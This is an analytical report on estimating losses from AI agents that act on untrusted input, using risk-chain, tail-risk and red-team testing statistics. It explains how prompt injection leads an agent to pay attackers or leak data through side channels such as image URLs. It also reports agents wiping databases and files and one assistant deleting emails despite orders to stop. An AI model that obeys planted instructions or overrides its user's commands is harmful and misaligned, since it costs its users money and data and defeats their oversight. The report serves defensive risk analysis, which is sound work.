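# Estimating rare, severe and correlated failures of AI agents that act on untrusted input

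## Agents, untrusted input and the events to be counted

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by calling tools that act on the world, such as email, payments or a command line. Most agents are built around a large language model, a program that generates text. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions, such as sending a message, paying an invoice or deleting a file. To do useful work, an agent has to read text that strangers wrote. Some strangers plant instructions in it that the agent then follows as if its own user had given them.

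Any one message is very unlikely to cause such a failure, but the overall risk can still be large. Agents read millions of messages, the harm from a single failure can range from nothing to the loss of everything in an account, and thousands of agents may run on the same model and fail on the same text. Anyone who deploys agents has to estimate the risk from events that tests seldom show, or limit the damage without that estimate. Both require a clear definition of which events to count.

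### What an agent reads

The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body of AI developers), adopts a working description of an agent as a system that uses external tools to pursue goals on a user's behalf. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) distinguishes agents, which plan and act without waiting for a person, from generative AI, which makes text, images or audio for people to use. This difference matters for estimating harm because an agent's bad payment may leave the account before anyone looks at it, whereas a person usually reads a chatbot's bad answer before it has any effect.

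Untrusted input is any content an agent reads that someone other than its user or operator could have written. Whether input is trusted depends on who can write to the channel it comes through, so an inbox open to the public is untrusted even when every email in it is honest. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) lists retrieved documents, web pages and tool results as examples. An agent's own notes can also be untrusted. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a malicious input can enter an agent's stored memory and resurface in a later task, long after the original source has gone.

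### Why a model cannot keep instructions and data apart

In a prompt injection, an agent follows instructions hidden in untrusted input as if its user had given them. Simon Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into saying something its makers forbid. In attacks on agents, the user is usually the victim. Indirect prompt injection is the variant in which the attacker never touches the system and only leaves text where a model will read it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and already listed email among the delivery routes.

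Prompt injection differs from SQL injection in a way that explains why it persists. Programmers largely solved SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model instead receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicts the next token from the whole sequence. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that nothing in this process inherently separates instructions from data.

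Developers try to add the separation afterwards by training models to give priority to the operator's instructions, wrapping outside text in tags, and running detectors over it. These measures make injection harder, but they work by shifting the model's tendencies, so they cannot guarantee protection. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", because it holds powers that an outsider lacks and an outsider can get it to use them. He writes that the weakness may never be fully fixed, which is a judgement about present language models rather than a proof. The chance that a model follows a planted instruction may be small, but the design gives no grounds for estimating it as zero.

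### From a planted email to a payment

Suppose an agent manages a small firm's mailbox and can pay its suppliers. An attacker sends the firm an email that looks like routine billing correspondence. The email contains an instruction, perhaps invisible to a human reader, to pay a certain sum to a certain account.

The next morning the user asks the agent to deal with the new mail. The harness fetches the email and places its text in the model's input, next to the user's request. If the injection works, the model generates a payment order with the attacker's account number in it. The harness passes the order to the payment service with the firm's valid credentials. The payment service treats the order as valid because it comes from an authorised client in the correct format. The money leaves the firm's account unless a payment limit or a bank's fraud check stops the payment.

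Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, describe a similar case, in which an agent reads an instruction to transfer funds in text from the web and carries it out. A poisoned email has also worked outside the laboratory. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) cites EchoLeak, a catalogued vulnerability through which such an email could extract sensitive data without any user interaction.

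### The risk chain

The attack has to get through several stages, and each has its own probability. Write *N* for the number of outside inputs the agents read in a year, *a* for the share of them that carry an attack, *c* for the chance that an attack causes a compromise, *h* for the chance that a compromise becomes harm, and *s* for the average severity, meaning the size of the loss once harm has occurred. Then:

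expected yearly loss = *N* × *a* × *c* × *h* × *s*

The first three factors give the number of compromises, and the last two convert that number into a monetary loss. Ghosh and colleagues likewise treat risk as a combination of the likelihood and severity of a harm, given the context and the controls in place.

Splitting the risk this way shows which link each piece of evidence bears on. A laboratory that places a malicious document directly in a model's input measures *c* and skips the earlier links. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* criticizes earlier experiments for showing what happens after a system retrieves a planted text, but not whether an ordinary query would ever retrieve it. This gap is serious for an agent that searches a large collection, but it matters less for one that opens every incoming email, since the attacker only needs the address.

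Each factor in the multiplication must describe the inputs that survived the previous stage, and fleet-wide averages might not describe them. Suppose one agent in ten can pay out $91,000 and the rest can pay out $1,000, for an average of $10,000. If attackers learn which agents have the high limit and write only to those, the average loss per successful theft is $91,000, and a calculation based on the fleet's average understates the damage about ninefold.

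### Compromise, harm and honest error

A compromise is an event in which an agent carries out an attacker's instruction, whether or not harm follows. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 defines a successful injection in nearly the same way, as one where the model follows the malicious instruction as if it had come from the user. Harm is the actual damage, such as lost money, leaked data or deleted files. Compromises often occur without harm. For example, if an attacker's instruction leads an agent to order a payment and the payment service rejects the unknown account, the firm has had a compromise but lost nothing. Whether a compromise causes harm depends largely on the agent's permissions. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an injection with limited effect in a tightly confined agent could cause a data leak in one with broad access to files and stored passwords.

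Compromises are worth counting separately from losses because they are more common. A firm that records only losses discards its near misses, which may be most of its evidence about *c*.

Agents can also cause harm without an attacker. For example, a supplier changes banks but forgets to update its invoice template, so the agent pays the old account. In an example from Ghosh and colleagues, a user asks an agent to plan the day efficiently, and it cancels a doctor's appointment. In the accounts, an honest error such as the misdirected payment may look exactly like theft. But last year's rate of honest errors is a fair guide to next year's as long as the agent and its work stay the same, because suppliers aren't trying to confuse the agent. Past rates are a less reliable guide to attacks, because an attacker who finds a wording that works will send it again.

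A forged invoice falls between an honest error and a compromise. It contains no planted instruction, and the agent does what its user asked while relying on false information, as a human clerk might. By the definition above, this is fraud, not a compromise. But forgers adapt, as attackers do, so a firm that counts forged invoices as honest errors will trust its statistics too much.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

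How much harm a compromise can do depends on what the agent can reach. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a combination of three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Each is ordinary on its own, and an email assistant usually has all three. An attacker who wants to steal data through the agent needs all of them, because the attacker's instructions arrive in the untrusted content and direct the agent to send private data out through the external channel.

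The outward channel is the easiest to overlook. An agent that cannot send email may still be able to load an image from a web address that contains the stolen text, and a link that the user clicks can leak the text in the same way. Willison observes that vendors who fixed such flaws usually did so by closing the channel, which fits the earlier point that nobody knows how to make the model reliably ignore the instruction. He adds that these fixes don't help users who combine tools from different vendors, since no single vendor sees the whole combination.

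The trifecta describes data theft, so it is not a complete test of danger. An agent that reads untrusted content and can make payments can lose money without revealing any secret. To cover both cases, David C suggests assuming that the impact is the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. This gives an upper limit on the loss but no estimate of how often losses reach it.

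### The example fleet

To illustrate the chain, suppose a company runs 10,000 agents that handle email and make payments. Together they read 1,000,000 outside messages a day, or 100 per agent. All figures in the table are invented for illustration.

| Link of the chain | Assumed value | Result over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs read | 1,000,000 outside messages a day | 365 million messages |
| Share that carry an attack | 1 in 10,000 | 36,500 attacks |
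| Chance of compromise | 0.2% per attack | 73 compromises |
| Chance that compromise becomes harm | 100% | 73 losses |
| Severity | $10,000, the most that one compromised agent can lose | $730,000 expected loss |

The company should expect about one compromise every five days, or one for every five million messages. The expected loss is $73 per agent per year. The last two rows assume the worst case, so $730,000 is the highest expected annual loss under these assumptions. If only half the compromises led to harm, at $4,000 each, the figure would fall to $146,000. The calculation also doesn't show whether the 73 compromises happen one at a time or all on the same afternoon because of a single email sent to everybody.

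Some links are much easier to estimate than others. The company can count the messages in its logs. Anthropic reports the same 0.2% figure for a single attempt against Claude Opus 5 on one benchmark, but a real attacker chooses the attack and may try more than once.

The share of messages that carry an attack is even less certain. The best counts come from the public web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for thousands of known injection phrases, checked the matches by a partly manual procedure, and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about 8 per million. At that rate the fleet would suffer about six compromises a year instead of 73. But many of those injections pose no financial threat. Some are requests to scrapers for random numbers, and others are meant to forbid the reuse of personal data or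 to expose bots. Across their whole collection, which also draws on two other sources, the researchers found only 13 attempts to extract data, on ten pages. Counting only those as attacks would reduce the fleet's expected loss to about $60 a year. The expected loss calculated from this one study therefore varies by a factor of about a thousand, depending on what counts as an attack.

The 9,676 pages are on just 285 hosts, so an agent's exposure depends heavily on where it browses, and a search for stock phrases will miss attacks that use new wording. Web pages are also a poor proxy for email, for which there is even less data. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) collected 208,095 distinct attacks on an email assistant from 839 participants, but they came from a public contest, so the dataset does not measure how often such messages appear in ordinary mail. Sublime Security's *Prompt injection attacks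 don't look like what you're seeing in social media* describes injection against agents that manage mailboxes as mostly proof of concept, but this is an email-security vendor's impression, not a measured rate. It could also go out of date quickly. Google's threat researchers scanned several snapshots of the public web and found mostly crude attempts, but malicious ones rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects more as agents become more valuable targets.

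The chance that a compromise leads to harm depends on the attacker's aims as well as the agent's permissions, so past incidents predict it poorly. The company can, however, choose the $10,000 ceiling, as long as something other than the model enforces it.

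## Average loss, tail loss and severity

The example fleet's expected loss of $730,000 a year is an average over all possible years. A fleet could have this average by losing about that much every year, or by losing nothing for 99 years and $73 million in the hundredth. These two cases need very different preparations. Banks and insurers have long faced this problem, and most of their measures also apply to agents.

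### Describing the tail

Let *L* be the total loss in a year. The expected loss, E[*L*], is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. An exceedance curve shows, for every amount *x*, the probability that *L* is greater than *x*. The curve contains the whole distribution, and two common measures summarise its far end:

- Value at risk is the loss that a year exceeds with only a stated probability. The 99% value at risk is the smallest *x* for which P(*L* > *x*) is at most 1%.
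- Expected shortfall is the average loss within the worst stated share of outcomes, such as the worst 1% for the 99% expected shortfall.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a monograph by two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, give the standard formula. Expected shortfall at level τ is the average of value at risk over all levels from τ up to 1:

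ES(τ) = 1/(1 − τ) × ∫ VaR(*u*) d*u*, with *u* running from τ to 1

The measures can differ widely, as two hypothetical deployments show. One loses $1,000 about ten times a year, with each loss independent of the others. The other has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of losing $10 million and otherwise loses nothing.

| Measure | Frequent small losses | Rare large loss |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $10,000 | $10,000 |
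| 99% value at risk | $18,000 | $0 |
| 99% expected shortfall | about $19,300 | $1 million |

The yearly number of frequent losses follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent events at a steady rate. With an average of ten, the count exceeds 17 in about 1.4% of years and 18 in about 0.7%, so the 99% value at risk is 18 losses. The deployment with the rare loss has a 0.1% chance of losing anything in a year. This is below 1%, so its 99% value at risk is zero. The worst 1% of outcomes is ten years in every thousand. Nine of those years have no loss and one has a loss of $10 million, so their average loss is $1 million.

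A manager who looked only at value at risk would therefore prefer the deployment that can lose $10 million. Expected shortfall corrects this ranking, but it is still a single number. A 1-in-100 chance of losing $1 million has the same expected loss and the same 99% expected shortfall as the 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $10 million. A firm with $2 million in reserve would survive the smaller loss but not the larger. Only the exceedance curve, or expected shortfall at several levels, shows the difference.

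### Splitting a risk

Value at risk can also rise when a firm spreads its money across independent agents, which makes it a poor guide to how much money to entrust to one agent. Suppose an agent controls $1 million and has a 0.9% chance each year of losing all of it. The 99% value at risk is zero, because the chance of any loss is below 1%. If the firm instead splits the money between two agents, each with an independent 0.9% chance of losing its $500,000, the expected loss is still $9,000, and the chance of losing the full million falls from 0.9% to less than 0.01%. But the chance of losing something rises to 1.8%, so the value at risk rises from zero to $500,000.

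Expected shortfall falls from $900,000 to about $504,000 in the same example, and a split can never raise it. In the worst 1% of outcomes for the combined loss, one agent's average loss cannot exceed its average in its own worst 1%, which is by definition the 1% of outcomes where its average loss is highest. The same holds for the other agent, so the expected shortfall of the total is at most the sum of the two separate expected shortfalls.

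This property, subadditivity, is one of four that *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposes as requirements for a measure of risk. The others are that risk is higher if the loss is larger in every outcome, that doubling a position doubles its risk, and that adding a guaranteed loss raises the risk by exactly that amount. Value at risk satisfies those three but can violate subadditivity, usually when losses are rare and large.

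Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, made expected shortfall practical to calculate. ("Conditional value at risk" is another name for it.) Their method finds the amount η that minimises

η + E[the part of *L* above η] / (1 − τ)

The minimum is the expected shortfall, and the η that achieves it is a value at risk. For the rare $10 million loss, η is zero and the average excess is $10,000. Dividing by 1% gives $1 million, as before. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, confirmed that the measure stays coherent for distributions built from scenarios and finite samples. A list of possible agent failures is such a distribution, and averaging only the losses above the value at risk can overstate its expected shortfall. For the rare loss, that average is $10 million, because it leaves out the nine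 harmless years in the worst 1%.

### When the average is enough

Expected loss is the right guide for a party that faces many independent losses, each small compared with what it owns. The example fleet nearly meets this condition if its thefts are independent and each costs $10,000. The yearly total then exceeds about $940,000, or 29% above the average, in only one year in a hundred, so the company can budget for it. This calculation no longer holds if one email compromises all 10,000 agents, since the loss could then reach $100 million.

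The owner's wealth matters as much as the number of losses. A common model of caution about money assumes that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to the owner. Under this model, an owner with $1 billion would pay about $10,050 a year to remove the 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $10 million, barely more than the expected loss. An owner with $11 million would pay about $26,000, because the loss would take most of the owner's wealth. To remove the frequent $1,000 losses in the other deployment, either owner would pay about $10,000. The Fortune (2026) report on agents that handle money quotes a related argument from the T54 team, who expect users who cannot cap their losses to delegate only low-risk tasks.

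But a firm's own expected loss often understates the total, because the firm can't lose more than its assets. A firm with $2 million in assets can lose at most $2 million, so its expected loss from the rare event is $2,000 a year. The remaining $8,000 falls on its customers, suppliers and creditors. The deployment may therefore make sense for the firm even if it costs everyone else more than they gain. A regulator weighing many such firms should count the full $10,000, and may reasonably use the average if the failures are independent and nobody's individual loss is ruinous.

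The average also assumes that all losses can be measured in a common unit. Nagaraj and Lee object that there is no defensible way to measure an exposed customer record and a compliance breach in the same unit. They also argue that a capital reserve has no counterpart for agents, since money cannot undo an irreversible action. This objection is convincing for leaked medical records but weaker for their example of an irrevocable payment, because the company can reimburse the victim from its reserves even if the thief keeps the money. Most of the example fleet's losses can be reimbursed in this way, so a dollar average makes sense for them.

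### Heavy tails

So far each loss has had a known size. Real severities vary, and in a distribution with a heavy tail, very large losses are common enough to dominate the total. The simplest model is the power law. For losses above a minimum *m*, the chance that a loss *S* exceeds *x* is

P(*S* > *x*) = (*m*/*x*)^α

The exponent α is the tail index. A loss ten times larger is a thousand times less likely when α = 3, but only ten times less likely when α = 1. The average loss is α*m*/(α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise.

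The index also decides how much a sample average is worth. The figures below assume a minimum loss of $1,000.

| Tail index α | True average | Share of total from the largest 1% of losses | Data needed to halve the error of the sample average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1,500 | 5% | 4 times as much |
| 1.5 | $3,000 | 22% | 8 times as much |
| 1.1 | $11,000 | 66% | about 2,000 times as much |
| 0.9 | infinite | no stable share | no amount is enough |

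With an index of 1.1, half of all samples of 100 losses contain nothing above about $92,000. The average in those samples is around $4,000, little more than a third of the true average. An analyst with such a sample would see no sign that its average is too low, because the large losses that make up most of the true average haven't occurred yet.

No company can lose an infinite sum, so when the calculated average is infinite, the actual average depends on the largest possible loss. With an index of 0.9, the average is about $16,000 if losses are capped at $10 million and $41,000 if they are capped at $10 billion. Past losses do not show what the cap is. Expected shortfall does not solve this problem, because it is infinite whenever the average is.

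Analysts rarely believe that one formula describes small and large losses alike. They pick a high threshold *u*, keep only the losses above it, and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the excess *y*:

P(*S* − *u* > *y*, given *S* > *u*) = (1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. A positive ξ gives a power-law tail with index 1/ξ, a ξ of zero gives a thin exponential tail, and a negative ξ gives a tail that ends at a maximum. Extreme value theory justifies this choice, since the excesses of most common distributions approach this form as the threshold rises. But a high threshold leaves few losses to fit, and a low one includes losses that the formula does not describe. Expected shortfall depends heavily on ξ. Far out in the tail, it is 1/(1 − ξ) times value at risk, which is about three times at ξ = 0.67 and eleven times at ξ = 0.91.

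A record of past cyber losses may not be enough to estimate a tail index, because two competent analysts could fit it very differently. One might fit a power law with an index of 1.1, and the other a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. Both fits can have a median of $1,900 and a 1-in-100 loss of $66,000, but the 1-in-10,000 loss is $4.3 million under the power law and about $550,000 under the lognormal. The average loss is $11,000 under the power law and $6,000 under the lognormal. A record of 300 losses would contain only about three beyond the 1-in-100 point, too few to show which fit is right.

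Without the $10,000 cap on each theft, the example fleet could have a similar average loss but a much larger tail loss. Suppose theft sizes followed the power law with a minimum of $1,000 and an index of 1.1. The expected yearly loss would be about $800,000, close to the original figure, and the largest theft in a typical year would be around $69,000. In one year in a hundred, a single theft would exceed $3.2 million, more than three times the capped fleet's total loss in a similarly bad year.

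### Past losses as a guide to severity

There are two ways to estimate the severity of an agent's failures. One is to fit a distribution to past losses. Banks do this for operational losses such as fraud. They model how often losses occur and how large they are, using a heavy-tailed distribution for the sizes, then combine the two models to simulate many years of losses. Nagaraj and Lee think this method suits agents better than the models banks use for loans, which rely on stable default rates. However, they have no data on agent losses to fit, and their parameter values are illustrative.

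Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that there are no closed histories of insurance claims for agents yet. They instead use a simulated portfolio, real records of tool use and public data on other incidents. They use 10,037 incidents from VCDB, a public collection of security incidents, to check that their scheme covers the relevant kinds of loss. These incidents do not show how large the losses are when an agent fails.

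Many public accounts describe damage by single agents, but they are hard to convert into severities. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports that the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and that backups restored only part of the data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server erased months of work on a finished TV season.

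In a 2026 case, a small oversight led to a large loss. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes how a developer told Claude Code, a coding agent, to work on copies and leave the original files alone. The old test environment contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to another location, in this case the live files. The agent wrote a cleanup script that protected the junctions but not the folders nested below them, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. In 103 seconds the script removed about 55,550 files, of which 48,218 were live. It also destroyed the stored history that would have allowed recovery, and the developer had no proper remote backup.

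The closest case to the example fleet involves email. 24tv.ua's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия* ("Claude Code deleted 48,000 of a user's files without consent") reports that in February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, connected the assistant OpenClaw to her mailbox. It had worked correctly on a test account, but on her main account it deleted and archived hundreds of messages despite her orders to stop. The case is hard to use as evidence about severity because her loss depended on which messages mattered and how many she could restore from the archive.

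All these accounts concern errors, with no attacker involved. Cyera, which sells data security, collects 188 more such cases in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. We can learn little from these cases about how large a theft by prompt injection would be, because accidents don't seek out the most valuable target as a thief would.

Publicly reported incidents are also a skewed sample. The account of the 48,218 files comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, and it spread partly because readers found the agent's apology funny. A firm that loses $3,000 and recovers it has no reason to tell anyone, and one that loses millions may have good reason to stay silent. Suppose agents cause 1,000 losses of $1,000 and ten of $1 million, and the public hears of 1% of the small ones and half of the large ones. The average reported loss would be $334,000, roughly thirty times the true average of about $11,000,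 and the reports would omit more than 98% of the incidents. A tail fitted to such reports would be distorted too, and nobody knows the reporting rates needed to correct it.

### Severity from reach, reversal and detection

The other way to estimate severity is to examine the deployment itself. It requires three facts about the agent: what it can reach, whether someone can reverse its actions, and how long detection takes. Nagaraj and Lee combine them much as a bank combines its exposure to a borrower with the share it expects to recover. In simplified form,

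expected severity = amount within reach × (1 − ψ)

where ψ is the chance of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the chance of repairing it once detected.

In the example fleet, a compromised agent has access to $10,000. Suppose the company notices 60% of thefts while its bank can still recall the money, and half of those recalls succeed in full while the rest fail. Then ψ is 0.3, the expected severity is $7,000, and the fleet's expected yearly loss falls from $730,000 to $511,000. The worst case does not change, because 70% of thefts still cost the full $10,000, and recovery would lower it only if it were certain to work.

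Detection can also reduce severity if it comes before the loss is complete. If a compromised agent sends the attacker $1,000 every ten minutes, an alarm that stops it after half an hour limits the theft to $3,000. An alarm that takes longer than 100 minutes is too late, because the agent has already paid out all it can. If a database is deleted in nine seconds, nobody has time to intervene, and severity depends entirely on whether a usable backup exists.

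An agent's reach is easy to underestimate because its everyday actions may use only a small part of its permissions, but an attacker will try the rest. Nagaraj and Lee compare unused permissions to undrawn bank credit lines, which customers tend to draw on when they are in trouble. An inventory of reach should therefore start from the agent's credentials rather than its logs, which only record what it has done so far.

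The attacker can also change several factors at once. Suppose half of the fleet's compromises come from crude attackers who reach $2,000, of which the company recovers 80%, and the other half come from skilled attackers who reach $10,000 and delay detection until nothing is recoverable. The average severity is $5,200, but multiplying the average reach, $6,000, by the average unrecovered share, 60%, gives only $3,600. Nagaraj and Lee borrow the banking term "wrong-way risk" for factors that worsen together like this. In their simulation, the true expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the separate averages. Attacks occurred in only 3% of all episodes but triggered 98% of the worst 1%. Because Nagaraj and Lee chose the inputs, these figures demonstrate the mechanism but can't be used to determine how large a company's own correction should be.

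Xu and colleagues apply similar ideas to individual actions. Their score multiplies an action's irreversibility by a weighted sum of other features, including how widely it can cause damage. An action that only reads data therefore scores zero, however much data it reads. This is sensible when the concern is deletion, but the score would miss a leak, where reading data is the first step toward irreversible harm. On 5,000 recorded runs of coding agents, the score ranked a risky run above a safe one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for chance and 68% for a trained neural network.

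They also show that the choice of model is a poor guide to severity. In their simulated portfolio, a price based only on the product was wrong by an average of $17,700 per task. Adding the customer, the task and the agent's recorded actions reduced the error to $569. Much of that improvement comes from the design of the simulation, which used fixed rules to compute the "true" losses from those same features. These details would still plausibly reduce the error in practice, since the same database command can be harmless for an analyst and ruinous for a payment firm.

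Ordinary performance tests are a poor source for estimates of average loss, tail loss or severity. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) points out that standard accuracy scores count a badly formatted answer and a deleted production database as one failure each. It recommends defining explicit constraints for each deployment and recording how often the agent violates them separately from how serious each violation is.

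### Loss by degree of automation

How much of a failure turns into loss depends on how freely the agent acts. An agent may pay an invoice outright, prepare it for a person to approve, or only recommend payment. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, put this into a formula for the expected loss per decision:

E[Loss] = P(*F*) × P(*H* | *F*, *A*) × E[*S* | *H*]

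*F* is a failure of the system, *H* is harm, *S* is severity, and *A* is the level of automation between 0 and 1. The middle factor corresponds to *h*, the chance that a compromise becomes harm, in the example fleet's risk chain. Srivastava and Sah set *A* to the highest of three scores: how much authority the system has to decide, how hard it is for people to override it, and how slowly they detect failures. A high score on any one of these therefore makes the whole deployment count as highly automated.

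Their worked example is a lender that processes 1,000 applications a month, with failures in 3% of decisions and an average harm of $50,000 per failure. If 85% of failures take effect without human intervention, the lender expects to lose $1,275,000 a month. If reviewers let through only 15%, it expects to lose $225,000. Review that costs $100,000 a month would therefore save far more than it costs. The 85% and 15% are assumptions, so the example shows what oversight would be worth if it worked that well.

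The formula follows from basic probability if its assumptions hold, but several are doubtful for agents that read untrusted input. It assumes that harm requires a system failure, but in the forged invoice case the agent does what its user asked and the money is still lost. A companion result treats harm as certain once a failed output takes effect, which overstates the danger when a payment service rejects the attacker's account.

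The formula also assumes that automation does not change how often the system fails. Srivastava and Sah concede that it might, for instance if highly automated systems get more testing. A stronger reason to doubt the assumption is that attackers have an incentive to seek out unsupervised agents. Longer unsupervised runs also make a failure more likely. If each step has a 0.1% chance of a harmful action, the chance of at least one is 9.5% over 100 steps and 18.1% over 200. Nagaraj and Lee describe this growth as faster than proportional, but under their formula, 1 − (1 − *q*)^*T* for a chance *q* over *T* steps, the second figure is slightly less than double the first.

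Severity poses a bigger problem. Srivastava and Sah hold it fixed when they calculate the effect of more automation, yet they observe elsewhere in the paper that an agent's failures can compound before anyone detects them. If the example fleet's two earlier totals are the expected losses with supervision ($146,000) and without it ($730,000), the loss is five times higher without supervision. The chance of harm only doubles, from 50% to 100%, so the remaining factor of 2.5 comes from an increase in severity, which their calculation omits.

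They also argue that when most failures turn into harm, money should shift from improving the model to controlling its deployment. That doesn't follow, because expected loss is halved by halving either the failure rate or the share of failures that turn into harm. For the lender, lowering the failure rate by one percentage point saves $425 per decision, while lowering the share that turns into harm from 85% to 84% saves $15. Whether controls are the better purchase depends on their cost and effectiveness, and they may be if they are cheap and largely untried.

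Srivastava and Sah illustrate the formula with Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. They set the expected loss equal to the realised loss, use 0.9 for the chance of harm and $500 million for the exposure, and infer that the deployment had a 98% chance of failing. One event cannot support that inference. If the chance of failure had been 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would have been $450,000, but the firm could still have lost $440 million that day. The same reasoning, applied to the rare $10 million loss in the year it happened, would imply that the loss was certain. Their estimates that better oversight or testing would have cut the expected loss by 83% or 90% start from the same mistake.

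*Quantifying Automation Risk in Financial AI* uses the same formula and covers 203 financial incidents from 1998 to 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. It classifies the incidents by keywords. Failures in highly automated systems were 5.76 times as likely to cause harm as those in systems under human supervision, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.53 to 8.37, so the effect could be anywhere from modest to very large. Reporting could also bias the ratio in either direction. The ratio comes out too low if the database misses harmless failures under supervision, such as a bad payment that a reviewer quietly stops, and too high if it misses harmless errors by automated systems that nobody notices. Srivastava and Sah leave empirical testing of their general version to future work. They call for more than 500 incidents, expert classification instead of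 keywords, and logs of failures that people caught before they caused harm.

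## What a test without failures shows

The estimate of the example fleet's expected loss assumes that an attack has a 0.2% chance of causing a compromise. A company would want to replace this assumption with a rate measured by testing its own agents. But a well-protected agent may get through the whole test without a compromise, and the company can't then use zero as the rate, because a longer test might have found a failure. A test without failures gives only an upper bound on the failure rate. The bound is lower when there are more trials and when each trial adds more new information to the others.

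### The rule of three

Suppose that each of *n* independent trials has the same chance *p* of failure. The chance that all of them pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a failure rate of 1%, a run of 100 trials comes out clean 37% of the time, so a clean run of 100 does not rule that rate out. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

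The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works for large *n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million independent trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total rises to about 4.7 million. An agent must fail much less often than one in a million to have a good chance of passing. An agent with a failure rate of one in a million would pass the three-million-trial test only 5% of the time, and one with a rate of one in ten million would pass 74% of the time.

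For the example fleet, confirming the assumed 0.2% compromise rate would take about 1,500 independent attacks without a compromise. The fleet faces 36,500 attacks a year, so showing that it should expect less than one compromise a year would take about 110,000 such attacks.

### Ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 as a browsing agent in a test with auto mode on. Auto mode is Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, which scan incoming content for injections and block outgoing actions that look dangerous. The test had 129 scenarios, and the attacker had ten attempts in each. The scenarios were built so that the agent always saw an attack written by professional red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it).

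For this result, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 2.3% per scenario if *n* is the number of scenarios (129), or 0.23% per attempt if *n* is the number of attempts (1,290). The 0.23% bound is valid only if all the attempts were independent, which is doubtful because the ten attempts in each scenario share the same task and setting.

In Anthropic's results without safeguards, successful attacks were strongly clustered. With extended reasoning on, roughly 48 of 1,290 attempts (about 3.7%) succeeded. These successes fell in only 11 scenarios, whereas independent successes at the same rate would have reached about 40. In a separate test of Claude Opus 5 operating a computer, every success came from one of the 14 scenarios.

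The effective sample size corrects for clustering by giving the number of independent trials that would carry the same information. With *m* attempts per scenario, it is

effective sample size = number of attempts / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two attempts in the same scenario. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always have the same result. If the 11 scenarios that failed without safeguards were equally easy to break, ρ was about 0.41. The table applies three values of ρ to the clean result and multiplies each bound by the fleet's 36,500 attacks a year.

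| Correlation within a scenario | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound per attack | Fleet compromises a year at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,290 | 0.23% | 85 |
| 0.41, as without safeguards | about 270 | 1.1% | about 400 |
| 1 | 129 | 2.3% | about 840 |

Nobody knows whether the rarer successful attacks that get past auto mode would cluster to the same degree, so the middle row is an illustration. Even the most favourable row does not confirm the fleet's assumed 73 compromises. The result also doesn't show that Claude Opus 5 is safer under auto mode than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8. Only one of 1,290 attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded, and if the two models had the same failure rate, that one success would have been equally likely to occur with either.

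A handful of attempts can also miss prompts that would fail if tried more often. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark on two small open models, first five times each and then, separately, 150 times each. The share of unsafe responses from Qwen 2.5 7B hardly changed, at 7.50% and 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Of the prompts that Qwen passed in all five early attempts, 16% failed at least once in the later 150. For the other model, Gemma 3n E4B, 3.8% of such prompts did.

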